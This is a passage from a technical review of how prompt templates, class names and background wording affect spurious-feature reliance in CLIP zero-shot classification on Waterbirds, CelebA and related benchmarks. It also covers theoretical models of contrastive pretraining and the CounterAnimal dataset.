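The ensemble uses the mean of the 80 scores, while SAGE in effect uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest. If all 80 templates give the same wrong answer, both methods give it too. The two methods can differ only on images where the templates give different answers, and on those images a single extreme score can outweigh the other 79 under SAGE.

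A large margin need not belong to a correct answer. In the toy example from the first section, the photograph of a waterbird on land was 0.3b − 0.7s, where b is the bird direction and s the scenery direction. Consider three templates with different amounts of scenery in w:

| Template | w | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenery | 1.2b | +0.36 | Waterbird |
| Some scenery | 1.2b + 0.8s | −0.20 | Landbird |
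| More scenery | 1.2b + 1.6s | −0.76 | Landbird |

With only the first two templates, SAGE selects the one without scenery and classifies the image correctly. Adding the third makes it select the template that depends most on the background. The length of wⱼ also affects the selection, because a template that puts the two class prompts further apart produces larger margins on most images, whether or not it classifies them correctly.

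Ye and colleagues support the rule with a theorem, but the proof does not show that a biased prompt produces a small margin, as the rule requires. The theorem considers an image whose true class is c₂ and a prompt for the wrong class c₁ that shares a spurious feature with the image. The proof assumes that the probability of c₂ is close to zero and concludes that the model favours c₁, which is a confident mistake with a wide margin. Ye and colleagues then claim that a biased prompt makes the two probabilities almost equal, so that a small margin would reveal the bias, but the proof's assumption about c₂ suggests a wide margin instead.

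The case for SAGE is therefore empirical. On CelebA, Ye and colleagues found a positive correlation between a template's separation score and its worst-group accuracy for all five models. This is evidence about which templates are better overall, but it does not directly test choosing a different template for each image. They did not report the same analysis for Waterbirds, where background and bird conflict more strongly.

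SAGE has higher worst-group accuracy than both the plain baseline prompt and a random template for all five models on CelebA and for four of five on Waterbirds. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, it beats the baseline by 20.2 points, but a random template beats the baseline by 12.0, so selecting the template adds 8.2. The baseline prompt seems to have been an unlucky choice for this model, so a random template is the fairer comparison.

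SAGE's main failure is with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where it reaches 41.3%, 4.5 points below a random template and 7.1 below the ensemble. Ye and colleagues found that K = 5 worked best for this model and suggest that smaller models benefit from a wider range of prompts. The model's most extreme scores may also be wrong more often, in which case averaging several templates would reduce their effect. With ALIGN on Waterbirds, SAGE is 3 points below the plain baseline.

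Average accuracy can fall even when worst-group accuracy rises. On VLCS, an object benchmark that combines four photograph collections, ALIGN's worst-group accuracy rose from 34.1% to 37.5% while its average accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.9%.

### What the word "waterbird" contributes

The Waterbirds class names, "landbird" and "waterbird", contain the names of the backgrounds. CLIP's tokenizer probably splits a rare compound such as "landbird" into "land" and "bird". Prompts that don't mention a background separately can therefore still carry background information through the spelling of the class name, in addition to anything the model has learned about where the birds live.

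Chuang and colleagues measured how close the class prompts are to prompts that describe the spurious attribute. The cosine similarities were:

| Class | Land | Water | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 0.75 | 0.66 | | |
| Waterbird | 0.65 | 0.70 | | |
| Dark hair | | | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Blond hair | | | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Each class is biased towards its expected attribute, "landbird" (0.09) more strongly than "waterbird" (0.05). This may be because few web captions call a sparrow a "landbird", so the encoder would have to rely mostly on the words "land" and "bird".

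Chuang and colleagues take these similarities as a sign that the classifier uses the spurious attribute, but the size of the differences between them is a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. Replacing "land" with "water" raises the score along w, the difference between the two class embeddings, by 0.14, and replacing "male" with "female" raises it by 0.13. Yet in the same paper, ViT-L/14 has a gap of 39.1 points on Waterbirds and 14.9 on CelebA. Similarities between texts do not show how far a real background moves an image along w. They also leave out the class signal, which determines how much interference the classifier can tolerate.

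The "dark hair" prompt is closer to "male" than to "female", which should help CLIP classify dark-haired men in CelebA. If they are still the worst group for some backbones, this is more likely because the class includes bald and grey-haired men than because CLIP associates men with blond hair.

### Species names and descriptions

An alternative is to replace "waterbird" and "landbird" with species names. The classifier would compare each image with "a photo of a mallard", "a photo of a cardinal" and so on, then map the best match to one of the two classes. Confusing two species of gull would not matter, since both are waterbirds. The user's list of species would also apply the convention that kingfishers count as landbirds.

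There seems to be no published test on Waterbirds that replaces the two class names with species names and changes nothing else. The closest is *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, which replaced each class name with a list of labels. Its scoring rule, described earlier, differs from the usual one in other ways, so its results don't isolate the effect of the names.

Studies of species recognition indicate which names to use. *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition* (2023) compared common and scientific names on four datasets, two of which cover 200 bird species each. When it compared results by type of organism, common names were much more accurate for every type except plants. The paper suggests that scientific plant names are unusually frequent in the training captions. It found 65% of the plant names in LAION-400M, the web collection used to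 train the model. *Species196* (2023) also found that common names worked best on its own dataset. For most of the models it tested, descriptions of appearance from a language model did better than scientific names, but descriptions from MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images, did worse because many were irrelevant.

Neither study measured reliance on the background. Captions containing "albatross" probably accompany many pictures of the sea, even though the name does not include the word "water". Species names might strengthen the class signal by describing the birds more precisely, while leaving much of the attribute signal in place. In the score model, that would raise worst-group accuracy without making the classifier less sensitive to the background.

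How the classifier combines the names also matters. It can average the embeddings of all the names within each class, waterbird or landbird, which again gives one vector per class. Moayeri and colleagues argue that a single vector represents unusual members of a class poorly. In their tests, CLIP recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but only 52.0% of Arctic foxes, which can look more like a typical wolf. They instead keep a separate embedding for each kind or condition of an object and score a class by the mean of its 16 closest matches.

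Taking the single closest name is simpler, but on Waterbirds it could bias predictions toward "landbird". The test images correspond to about 156 landbird species and 44 waterbird species, so the closest name is more likely to be a landbird by chance. If similarities to the wrong names were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 156 would exceed the highest of 44 by almost half a standard deviation on average. Real similarities are correlated and the correct name has an advantage, so the effect should be smaller. A study could check for this bias by using the same number of names for each class.

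Prompts can also include descriptions such as "a bird with webbed feet", but again there seems to be no direct test of this on Waterbirds. In WaffleCLIP, earlier work cited by Moayeri and colleagues, adding random words or characters to the class name helped about as much as adding real descriptions. A test on Waterbirds would therefore need a control, since any improvement from mentioning webbed feet might come from averaging over more prompts rather than from the description itself.

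There is some evidence that specific words describe backgrounds better than general ones. Dai and Joshi removed a background direction from CLIP's image embeddings and classified Waterbirds as usual. With a ViT backbone, worst-group accuracy was 17.45% when they described the backgrounds as land and waterbody, and 46.57% when they used ocean, lake, forest and bamboo forest. It is not known whether specific words also work better for the names of the birds.

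### "Blond", "not blond" and "dark hair"

On CelebA, the class of people who are not blond is hard to name. "Dark hair" is a natural phrase, but it leaves out the bald and grey-haired men discussed earlier. "Not blond" covers the class exactly but may work badly in CLIP, because captions usually describe what a picture shows and so give the model few examples of what "not" means. Both prompts would also contain the word "blond", so their embeddings could be close together, and the difference between them could depend on incidental features of the wording.

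A third approach would use separate prompts for black hair, brown hair, grey hair and a bald head to represent the non-blond class. These prompts describe the class better, but classifying by the closest match would favour "not blond" for the same reason that a long list of species favours "landbird".

Even the spelling of "blond" could carry information about gender. Many English writers use "blonde" for women and "blond" for men, so "blonde hair" may appear more often beside pictures of women. Lu and colleagues used "blonde", and Zhang and Ré used "blond". If the spelling matters, "blonde" should lower accuracy on blond men relative to blond women. This cannot be tested with the published figures, because the two papers differ in other ways and do not report all four groups. No published comparison seems to vary only the spelling or only the name of the non-blond class. Either experiment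 would need just a few new text embeddings.

### Why one change of wording has several effects

A new template or class name changes w, and w determines the offset, the attribute signal and the class signal together. Let m be the average image embedding, with the four groups weighted equally, and let d be half the difference between the average embeddings on water and on land. Before division by the noise, the offset is m·w and the attribute signal is d·w. If new wording changes w to w + δ, then

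change in offset = m·δ

change in attribute signal = d·δ

The noise, √(wᵀΣw), changes as well. Wording leaves reliance on the background alone only in the special case where these changes cancel.

The offset is probably the more sensitive of the two. The vector m contains what all the images have in common, for example that they are photographs and show birds, so it is likely to be much longer than d. A small δ in that direction moves every score the same way. Template words appear in both prompts and largely cancel in w, but the remainder can still have a component along m. Different class names leave a larger remainder and can also point towards different scenery. Templates therefore probably act mainly through the offset and class names through both, although nobody seems to have measured this.

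Worst-group accuracy alone does not show whether a new prompt changed the attribute signal or the offset. In the worked example of the previous section, removing the offset raised worst-group accuracy from 46% to 66%, and a new template could do the same. A class name that halved the attribute signal from 0.6 to 0.3 but moved the offset from −0.5 to −0.8 would leave worst-group accuracy at 46%, hiding the improvement in the attribute signal. A study of prompt wording therefore has to report all four group accuracies for every prompt to separate the two effects.

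### Choosing prompts with labelled data

Zhang and Ré chose their templates by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires class and background labels. Someone with only class names and unlabelled images could not run this search, so the result is not strictly zero-shot.

Using labels to choose a template can matter even though choosing one of 80 conveys at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3, bits of information, far less than training a classifier does. If the offset causes much of the error, one well-chosen number can correct it. Subtracting the mean image embedding, which amounts to a change of cut-off, raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 22 points in the experiment described earlier. A template search can find a better offset in the same way. Anyone with labelled validation images could also use them to set the cut-off directly, so the right comparison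 for a template chosen with labels is a cut-off chosen with the same labels.

Searching for a template does not guarantee a good one. Zhang and Ré's worst-group accuracy of 25.7% for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is well below the 39.6% that Ye and colleagues obtained with random templates. A likely reason is that Zhang and Ré list one Waterbirds template for all CLIP backbones, "This is a picture of a ...", which may not suit ViT-L/14 if they chose it on ResNet-50. The validation split also has only 133 waterbirds on each background. At 40% accuracy the margin of error is about 8 points, so the ranking of similar templates is uncertain.

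Labels can also influence less formal choices. Ye and colleagues set SAGE's default to K = 1 after comparing worst-group accuracy for five values of K on Waterbirds and CelebA. SAGE classifies images without labels, but that comparison required them. A researcher who rewrites a prompt after seeing a poor test result also uses labels, usually without recording it, and the rewriting makes the test score too optimistic.

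The safest course is to fix the wording in advance or report results for a whole published set of templates. With saved image embeddings, testing 80 templates with two class names requires only 160 text embeddings. The median and range of the 80 worst-group accuracies would show whether a baseline such as 27.6% is typical of the model or specific to one poorly performing template.

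## Prompts that name the background or the gender

A prompt can also mention the spurious attribute. If both class prompts state that the bird is in a forest, the forest might stop counting in favour of "landbird". Published results vary widely. On Waterbirds, naming the background raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points for one model and lowered it by 44 for another.

### Four kinds of prompt

Setlur and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt with ViT-L/14. The table gives worst-group, then average accuracy, in per cent.

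| Content of the prompt | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Class only | 59.38 / 91.97 | 77.69 / 81.11 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 61.37 / 92.58 | 86.73 / 90.28 |
| Class and attribute together | 57.38 / 88.15 | 78.54 / 83.11 |
| Attribute only | 90.55 / 96.33 | 95.01 / 99.15 |

The last row shows how well CLIP recognises the attribute when given prompts such as "Bird in front of water." CLIP recognises the background much more reliably than the bird, and Setlur and colleagues use its background predictions in place of human labels to train a classifier.

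According to the paper, telling the model to ignore the attribute had no substantial effect on worst-group accuracy. That fits the 2-point gain on Waterbirds but not the 9-point gain on CelebA. The appendix does not explain the CelebA gain because it includes no CelebA prompts. Its only "ignore" prompt is for a language model that judges toxic comments, and the class-only prompt for that task already contains a similar instruction. The paper also swaps CelebA's class and attribute when describing the task, so it is unclear whether the prompt said to ignore gender or hair colour.

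CLIP is not trained to follow instructions, so it probably did not follow "ignore the gender." The phrase works as another prompt template, and in Ye and colleagues' CelebA test, a random template raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points for the same backbone.

The figures also suggest that the threshold offset changed. In the standard test split, no whole number of correct images in either blond group gives an accuracy of 77.69%, so the worst group with class-only prompts was dark-haired men or dark-haired women. Non-blond people make up 87% of the test images, and average accuracy rose by nearly the same amount as worst-group accuracy. A shift towards predicting "dark hair" would produce both gains.

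Setlur and colleagues report that prompts naming both the class and the attribute change accuracy by less than 1%. This holds for CelebA, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 2 points. In their table, they label the row for these prompts as predicting both the class and the attribute, but they don't say whether an answer counts as correct when only the class is right. If both had to be right, accuracy on the class alone could be higher than the table shows.

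### Group prompts on other models

A classifier with group prompts compares each image with four texts, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background", and predicts the class named in the best match. The table shows worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Source | Model | Class prompts | Group prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 55.9 / 87.8 |
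| Lu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 35.36 / 80.64 | 49.84 / 70.96 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 27.9 / 80.7 | 43.5 / 81.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 41.37 / 68.48 | 43.46 / 66.79 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 10.4 / 70.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 31.93 / 83.72 | 10.44 / 56.12 |
| Adila and colleagues | ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 5.8 / 72.5 |
| Adila and colleagues | AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 29.4 / 82.4 |

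Group prompts raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy in both papers that tested it, and sharply lowered that of ViT-L/14 and ALIGN. ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy of 10.44% matches 67 correct answers out of the 642 images in a waterbird group, and no number of correct answers in a landbird group would give that percentage. The classifier therefore labeled almost 90% of the birds in one waterbird group as landbirds.

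In the two ViT-B/32 rows, the effect of group prompts depends heavily on the class-prompt baseline. Adila et al. and Lu et al. report almost the same worst-group accuracy with group prompts, 43.5% and 43.46%, although their averages differ by about 15 points. Their worst-group accuracies with class prompts differ by more than 13 points, so group prompts gain 15.6 points in one paper and 2.1 in the other. On CelebA, both papers report 74.9% with group prompts for ViT-B/32, which is a gain of 2.2 points over the baseline in one paper and a loss of 4.0 in the other.

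The other CelebA changes are mostly small losses. In Lu and colleagues' tests, ViT-L/14 fell from 73.35% to 68.94%, while ResNet-50 rose from 69.69% to 70.59%. The losses were larger on the medical datasets. On ISIC, a skin lesion dataset, average accuracy fell from 70.21% to 30.05%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Zhang and Ré found that naming the group in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy on Living-17 from 6.0% to 30.0% and average accuracy from 86.7% to 90.6%. The groups there are subclasses, so the added words presumably described the animal itself. Naming a gibbon gives CLIP more information about what to look for, which naming the forest behind a bird does not.

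### Why naming the background can backfire

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that the embedding of a composite phrase is often close to a sum of parts. For a group prompt with class y and background a, both +1 or −1 as before, that means

t(y, a) ≈ t₀ + y·e + a·f

where e is the contribution of the bird's name and f that of the background words. If this were exact, naming the background would not help. On a photograph of a forest, the words "land background" would raise the match with both land prompts by the same amount, and the classifier would still choose between the birds by the sign of u·e. Any water that the word "waterbird" brings into e would remain there.

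The toy example from the first section shows this. The photograph of a waterbird on land was 0.3b − 0.7s, where b is the bird direction and s the scenery direction, and the class prompts were 0.6b + 0.4s and −0.6b − 0.4s. Suppose that "with a land background" adds −0.8s to each:

| Prompt | Embedding | Match with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, land background | 0.6b − 0.4s | 0.46 |
| Landbird, land background | −0.6b − 1.2s | 0.66 |

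"Landbird" wins by 0.20, exactly as it did without the extra words.

Real embeddings don't exactly equal the sum, and the difference can hurt accuracy. *PerceptionCLIP* cites earlier evidence that CLIP treats a text somewhat like an unordered bag of words. "A waterbird with a land background" contains both "water" and "land", while "a landbird with a land background" contains "land" twice. If having both words in the first prompt weakened the scenery part of its embedding from −0.4s to −0.1s, that prompt's match would fall to 0.25 and "landbird" would win by 0.41. The weight on scenery when choosing between the two land prompts would grow from 0.8 to 1.1.

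Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found signs of such confusion in ViT-L/14. For photographs of waterbirds on land, the similarities to "a photo of a waterbird in land" and "a photo of a landbird in water" largely overlapped. The two prompts differ only in the positions of "water" and "land". Setlur and colleagues wrote "in front of forest" instead, which avoids repeating "land", and lost only 2 points with the same backbone, though this is no more than a hint because their baseline was different.

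Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 can have the opposite effect. It shrinks the landbird prompt in the table more, because that prompt has the larger scenery part. If b and s made up the whole of each embedding, the rescaled matches would be 0.64 for "waterbird" and 0.49 for "landbird", and the answer would be correct. The balance between these effects depends on both the wording and the text encoder, so the same prompts can help one CLIP model and hurt another.

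### Correcting each prompt's general advantage

A two-class classifier has one threshold offset. With four group prompts, each prompt can have its own general advantage, a tendency to match all images more or less closely than the others do. Mean-centring removes these advantages, because it lowers the score of each prompt t by its own constant, ū·t, where ū is the average image embedding. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds with group prompts as well as class prompts:

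| Backbone | Class prompts, centred | Group prompts, plain | Group prompts, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.19 / 70.52 | 43.46 / 66.79 | 58.88 / 78.82 |
| ViT-L/14 | 53.66 / 75.89 | 10.44 / 56.12 | 66.51 / 83.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 45.76 / 70.12 | 49.84 / 70.96 | 58.41 / 78.18 |

The plain figures come from the paper's main results, because its centring table mostly repeats the class-prompt figures in that row, evidently by mistake.

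For ViT-L/14, centring raised worst-group accuracy with group prompts by 56 points, so most of the earlier loss must have come from prompts that were matched to too many images of every kind. With both classifiers centred, group prompts beat class prompts by 12 to 13 points on every backbone, and their average accuracy is higher too. This is the best evidence that naming the background can help. Centring requires a collection of images but no class labels, and the result may depend on how many images of each kind the collection contains.

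Prompts that name the background can also be averaged. Lu and colleagues test the "ideal words" method from *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, which averages each class's embeddings over the backgrounds. If each embedding were exactly the sum of a class vector and a background vector, this would give the same answers as choosing the best of the four group prompts. In their tests, averaging gave ViT-L/14 a worst-group accuracy of 64.17%, compared with 10.44% for group prompts. Such a sum may approximate the embeddings well but still miss differences large enough to decide most answers in a group. For ResNet-50, however, averaging reached 39.09%, almost 11 points below group prompts.

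### PerceptionCLIP

PerceptionCLIP first infers the context of an image, then classifies it given that context. It needs a list of possible contexts but no training. Let S(y, a) be the similarity between the image and a prompt that names class y and context a, such as "a photo of a waterbird, on land", scaled as CLIP scales it to compute probabilities.

1. Estimate the probability of each background by adding up the evidence from both classes:

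   p(a) = Σ_y exp(S(y, a)/τ) / Σ_y Σ_a exp(S(y, a)/τ)

2. For each background, compute the probability of each class given that background:

   p(y | a) = exp(S(y, a)) / Σ_y exp(S(y, a))

3. Weight these class probabilities by the background probabilities, p(y) = Σ_a p(a) · p(y | a), and choose the class with the highest total.

The temperature τ is separate from the one CLIP learns. A value above 1 makes the background probabilities more even, so a wrong background prediction does less harm.

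Suppose a photograph of a waterbird on land scores 25.0 for "waterbird, on land", 24.6 for "landbird, on land", 22.5 for "waterbird, on water" and 22.9 for "landbird, on water". With τ = 1, the probability of land is 89%. The probability of "waterbird" is 60% given land and 40% given water, for a total of 0.89 × 60% + 0.11 × 40% ≈ 58%, so the classifier answers "waterbird". Choosing the group prompt with the highest score would give the same answer here. The two methods differ when the highest-scoring prompt belongs to one class but the other class has the higher total probability.

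*PerceptionCLIP* tested two lists of backgrounds on Waterbirds. The short list has "on land" and "on water", and the long one adds nine more, including "in forest", "on beach" and "on a branch". The appendix states that these tests used the training images. The worst-group accuracies confirm this, since each matches a whole number of correct answers in one of the training groups:

| Backbone | No background | Two backgrounds | Eleven backgrounds |
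|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.07% (9 of 56) | 16.07% (9 of 56) | 35.71% (20 of 56) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28% (87 of 184) | 66.07% (37 of 56) | 60.33% (111 of 184) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79% (15 of 56) | 16.07% (9 of 56) | 41.07% (23 of 56) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.64% (25 of 56) | 44.94% (475 of 1,057) | 61.12% (646 of 1,057) |

The 56 images are waterbirds on land, the 184 are landbirds on water, and the 1,057 are waterbirds on water. Prompts naming two backgrounds clearly helped only ViT-B/32. Prompts naming eleven raised worst-group accuracy for every backbone, by 13 to 20 points, although ViT-B/32's average accuracy fell from 87.34% to 78.60%. A group of 56 images has a margin of error of about 12 points at these accuracies, so the size of most gains is uncertain. The plain-prompt results in the first column are also a poor comparison for test-set results from other papers because the group is so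 small.

In the last row, ViT-L/14 did worst on waterbirds over water with either list of backgrounds, even though the background should help in that group. Naming the water seems to have given "landbird" an advantage on water images. A prompt's general advantage would cause this kind of error, and centring might reduce it.

On CelebA, again with training images, naming the gender in the prompt raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 points for three backbones. For ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.36% to 74.31% and average accuracy fell from 86.98% to 80.30%. The gap between the two shrank from 9.61 to 5.99 points only because average accuracy fell more. Adding age and race to the prompt raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy to 80.84%.

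All these results use the τ among 1, 3, 5 and 10 that performed best on the dataset. Choosing it required labels for the same images, so the gains are somewhat optimistic.

The paper suggests that naming the background lets CLIP rely more on the bird. In heat maps for ViT-B/32, the bird's share of the average highlighting rose slightly, from 62.8% to 66.3%, when the prompts named the correct background. It did not rise when they named a wrong background or included random characters.

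On altered ImageNet photographs, such as ones turned upside down, describing the alteration correctly raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average. But a wrong description raised it by 0.57 points and random characters by 0.64, so about half the gain did not depend on what the words meant. The paper reports no such control for accuracy on Waterbirds.

Lu and colleagues later reported worst-group accuracies for PerceptionCLIP of 59.78% for ViT-B/32, 54.12% for ViT-L/14 and 48.21% for ResNet-50. These match 110 of 184, 572 of 1,057 and 27 of 56 images correct, and no whole number of correct images in any test group gives the last two percentages. All three figures probably come from the training images as well. If so, the paper compares accuracy on training images with other methods' accuracy on test images.

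Accuracy also depended on how the prompt described the background. When Lu and colleagues reduced that description to a bare label, PerceptionCLIP's worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 59.78% to 23.37%. *PerceptionCLIP* acknowledges that synonyms can change the results noticeably and attributes this to CLIP.

### Broad and specific words for the background

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested how specific the words for the background should be, using ViT-L/14 and their method DAT*, which infers the backgrounds of its reference images from text prompts. They compared broad terms ("fluid" and "ground"), plain terms ("water" and "land"), and specific descriptions that averaged the embeddings of five terms per background, such as "lake water" and "river water" for water or "farmland" and "forest land" for land. Lu and colleagues had run a similar test with TIE*, an earlier method that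 also infers backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Method | Template | Broad | Plain | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT* | "A photo with a ... background" | 67.44 | 79.75 | 80.09 |
| DAT* | "A photo with a spurious feature, ..." | 67.60 | 79.91 | 80.18 |
| DAT* | The term alone | 68.69 | 82.09 | 80.37 |
| TIE* | "A photo with ..." | 53.97 | 61.60 | 65.26 |
| TIE* | "A photo with a spurious feature, ..." | 46.48 | 63.77 | 63.19 |
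| TIE* | The term alone | 45.90 | 60.62 | 59.56 |

Broad terms scored 8 to 17 points lower than the plain ones in every row, probably because few people would caption a photograph of a lake "fluid", and a method that misjudges the background will correct the image in the wrong direction. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also conclude that specific terms consistently improve the worst group, but with DAT* these terms beat "water" and "land" by at most 0.4 points, and they do worse when the prompt is the term alone. The evidence for avoiding broad terms is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing very specific ones.

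These tests mainly show which words help CLIP recognise a background. The words that do this best may not be the best to add to a class prompt, where "land", for example, may interfere with "landbird".

Using several descriptions can reduce the dependence on any one word. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues averaged five descriptions of each background, such as "ocean", "lake" and "river" for water. DAT*'s worst-group accuracy rose from 64.02% to 74.68% for ViT-B/32 and from 63.71% to 69.00% for ResNet-50, but hardly changed for ViT-L/14. Average accuracy, however, fell by 3.5 points for ViT-B/32 and by 8.8 for ResNet-50.

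## Pretraining, model size and tests on natural photographs

Prompts can change how much weight CLIP gives the scenery, but CLIP learned what the words mean from captioned web images. If most pictures captioned "gull" show the sea, a larger collection of such pictures will show it in about the same proportion, so more data need not weaken the association between gulls and the sea. Larger models might weaken it, but the test results are mixed. The gap on Waterbirds was no smaller for these models, but they lost less accuracy on natural photographs of animals in unusual surroundings.

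### A simplified model of pretraining

Setlur and colleagues worked out what contrastive training learns in a case small enough to solve with algebra. In terms of Waterbirds, each image has a bird type y (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and a background c (+1 for water, −1 for land). The two agree with probability p, which is above one half. The image encoder receives

- a bird signal x_r, equal to y plus normal noise with standard deviation σ
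- a background signal x_c, equal to c with no noise
- further noise that has nothing to do with either.

There are only four captions, all equally common: "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". The caption "waterbird" comes with a random picture of a waterbird, and "water" with a random picture that has a water background. Both encoders are linear and the embeddings have two dimensions. The loss is a relative of CLIP's that is easier to analyse:

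L = −2·E[φ(x)·ω(t)] + E[(φ(x′)·ω(t′))²]

Here φ is the image encoder and ω is the text encoder. The first average is over true image-caption pairs, and the second is over random pairs.

In the solution, "waterbird" and "water" have the same text embedding, (1, 1), and "landbird" and "land" share (1, −1). This happens because the two captions in each pair come with almost the same pictures when p is high. The zero-shot score for "waterbird" against "landbird" is then proportional to

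x_r · sin θ / √(σ² + 1) + x_c · cos θ

where θ lies between 0 and 45 degrees and shrinks as σ grows. The background always gets more weight than the bird. It has no noise, so images with the same background form a tighter cluster, and the loss favours tight clusters around each caption.

A waterbird on land has an average x_r of +1 and an average x_c of −1. Its average score is negative, so the classifier gets fewer than half of these images right. With p = 0.9 and σ = 1, the accuracy is about 15% for waterbirds on land and 99.9% for waterbirds over water. The classifier already minimizes the loss, and more data would not help because the calculation assumes an unlimited supply.

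### What the model leaves out

If the bird prompts and the background prompts have the same embeddings, they define the same classifier. For a waterbird on land, that classifier is right about the bird exactly when it is wrong about the background. In the earlier comparison of prompts, ViT-L/14 recognised the background in at least 90.55% of the images in every group, so identical classifiers would limit its accuracy on the birds to at most 9.45% in the groups with unusual backgrounds. Its actual accuracy in those groups was at least 59.38%. A model that assumes identical embeddings therefore explains the direction of the failure but greatly overestimates its size.

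The exaggeration comes partly from the tiny embeddings. The first dimension is the same for all four captions, so a single dimension has to serve for both birds and backgrounds. CLIP has hundreds. If both dimensions are free to separate the captions, the same loss has a different minimum. The background prompts then use x_c alone, and the score for the bird prompts is proportional to

(1 − q²) · x_r + q · σ² · x_c, where q = 2p − 1

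The background still has some weight because it helps identify the bird when the view of the bird is noisy, but that weight now depends strongly on the amount of noise. With p = 0.9 and σ = 1, accuracy on waterbirds on land is 11%. Halving σ raises it to 81%, while lowering p to 0.75 and keeping σ at 1 raises it to 63%.

This version also gives more sensible results when the correlation changes. Setlur and colleagues state that the worst group's error grows with p, but in their formula a larger p also increases θ, which shifts weight towards the bird and reduces the error.

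The two-dimensional version suggests that scale could help without better data. If a larger encoder represents the bird more clearly, σ falls and so does the weight on the background. Neither version includes captions that name both the bird and its surroundings, which might help an encoder distinguish the two. Both versions also assume that the pretraining data contain the correlation, which Setlur and colleagues did not measure in CLIP's data.

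### Do fuller captions help?

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar theoretical result for another simplified contrastive loss. If the background almost always matches the object in training and the background signal is strong enough, the model misclassifies about half or more of the images in which the two conflict.

They then tried captions that name the background. Their ColoredCOCO images show nine kinds of objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each kind has its own colour 80% of the time, and in the changed test images the colours are different. They fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 in three ways:

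| Training | Usual colours | Changed colours |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| CLIP's loss, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| CLIP's loss, captions name object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary supervised training | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Naming the colour did not help the model separate it from the object. With a ResNet-50, all three kinds of training scored below 6% on the changed colours. A weak text encoder could have caused this, so Wang and colleagues also trained on coloured digits with exact codes in place of text. Contrastive and supervised training again gave similar results.

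These experiments show that the contrastive loss offers little protection when the training set has a strong, simple correlation. They are weaker evidence about pretraining, because its hundreds of millions of varied images include many gulls away from the sea. The zero-shot row supports this, since the model lost only 1.9 points before fine-tuning.

### Larger models on Waterbirds

Setlur and colleagues compared ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. As the models and their training sets grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or widened for recognising the birds, but narrowed for recognising the background. The researchers saw the same pattern on two text tasks with language models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

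The image embeddings did improve with scale. Linear classifiers trained on labelled images to minimise the loss of the worst group had higher average and worst-group accuracy when the encoder was larger. In the main comparison, such a classifier reached 93.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 59.4% for the zero-shot prompts. The larger encoders therefore hold more usable information about the birds, which zero-shot classification with the prompts does not use.

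*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) describes a similar split on ordinary benchmarks. For models trained on 12 million image-text pairs, zero-shot accuracy rose and then fell as the text encoder grew, most clearly on fine-grained tasks such as telling similar species apart. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings did not fall in this way, so a zero-shot score can get worse even when the image encoder does not.

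Three backbones provide only weak evidence of a scaling trend, and the gap on Waterbirds also includes the threshold offset. In Lu and colleagues' results, the worst group changes from landbirds to waterbirds between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, so worst-group accuracy could fall even if the larger model relied less on the background.

### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on natural photographs. They took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They went through the photographs by hand, removing mislabelled, damaged and unclear ones and labelling the backgrounds of the rest with terms such as snow, grass, water and sky.

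They then ran one model on the photographs, a ViT-B/32 trained on the web collection LAION-400M. They used the prompt "A photo of ...", and the model chose among all 1,000 ImageNet names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became that animal's "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its "hard" group. The finished set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

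In the standard example, the model recognised 97.62% of ice bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. The grass figures for several models are consistent with a group of 110 photographs, which gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the difference is well outside sampling error. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76% against the sky to 41.84% in trees.

The vultures also show a weakness of natural photographs, which is that pose changes along with the background. A bird in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. This fits the masking experiment described earlier, in which Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the scenery with grey and more than half of ViT-L/14's drop remained.

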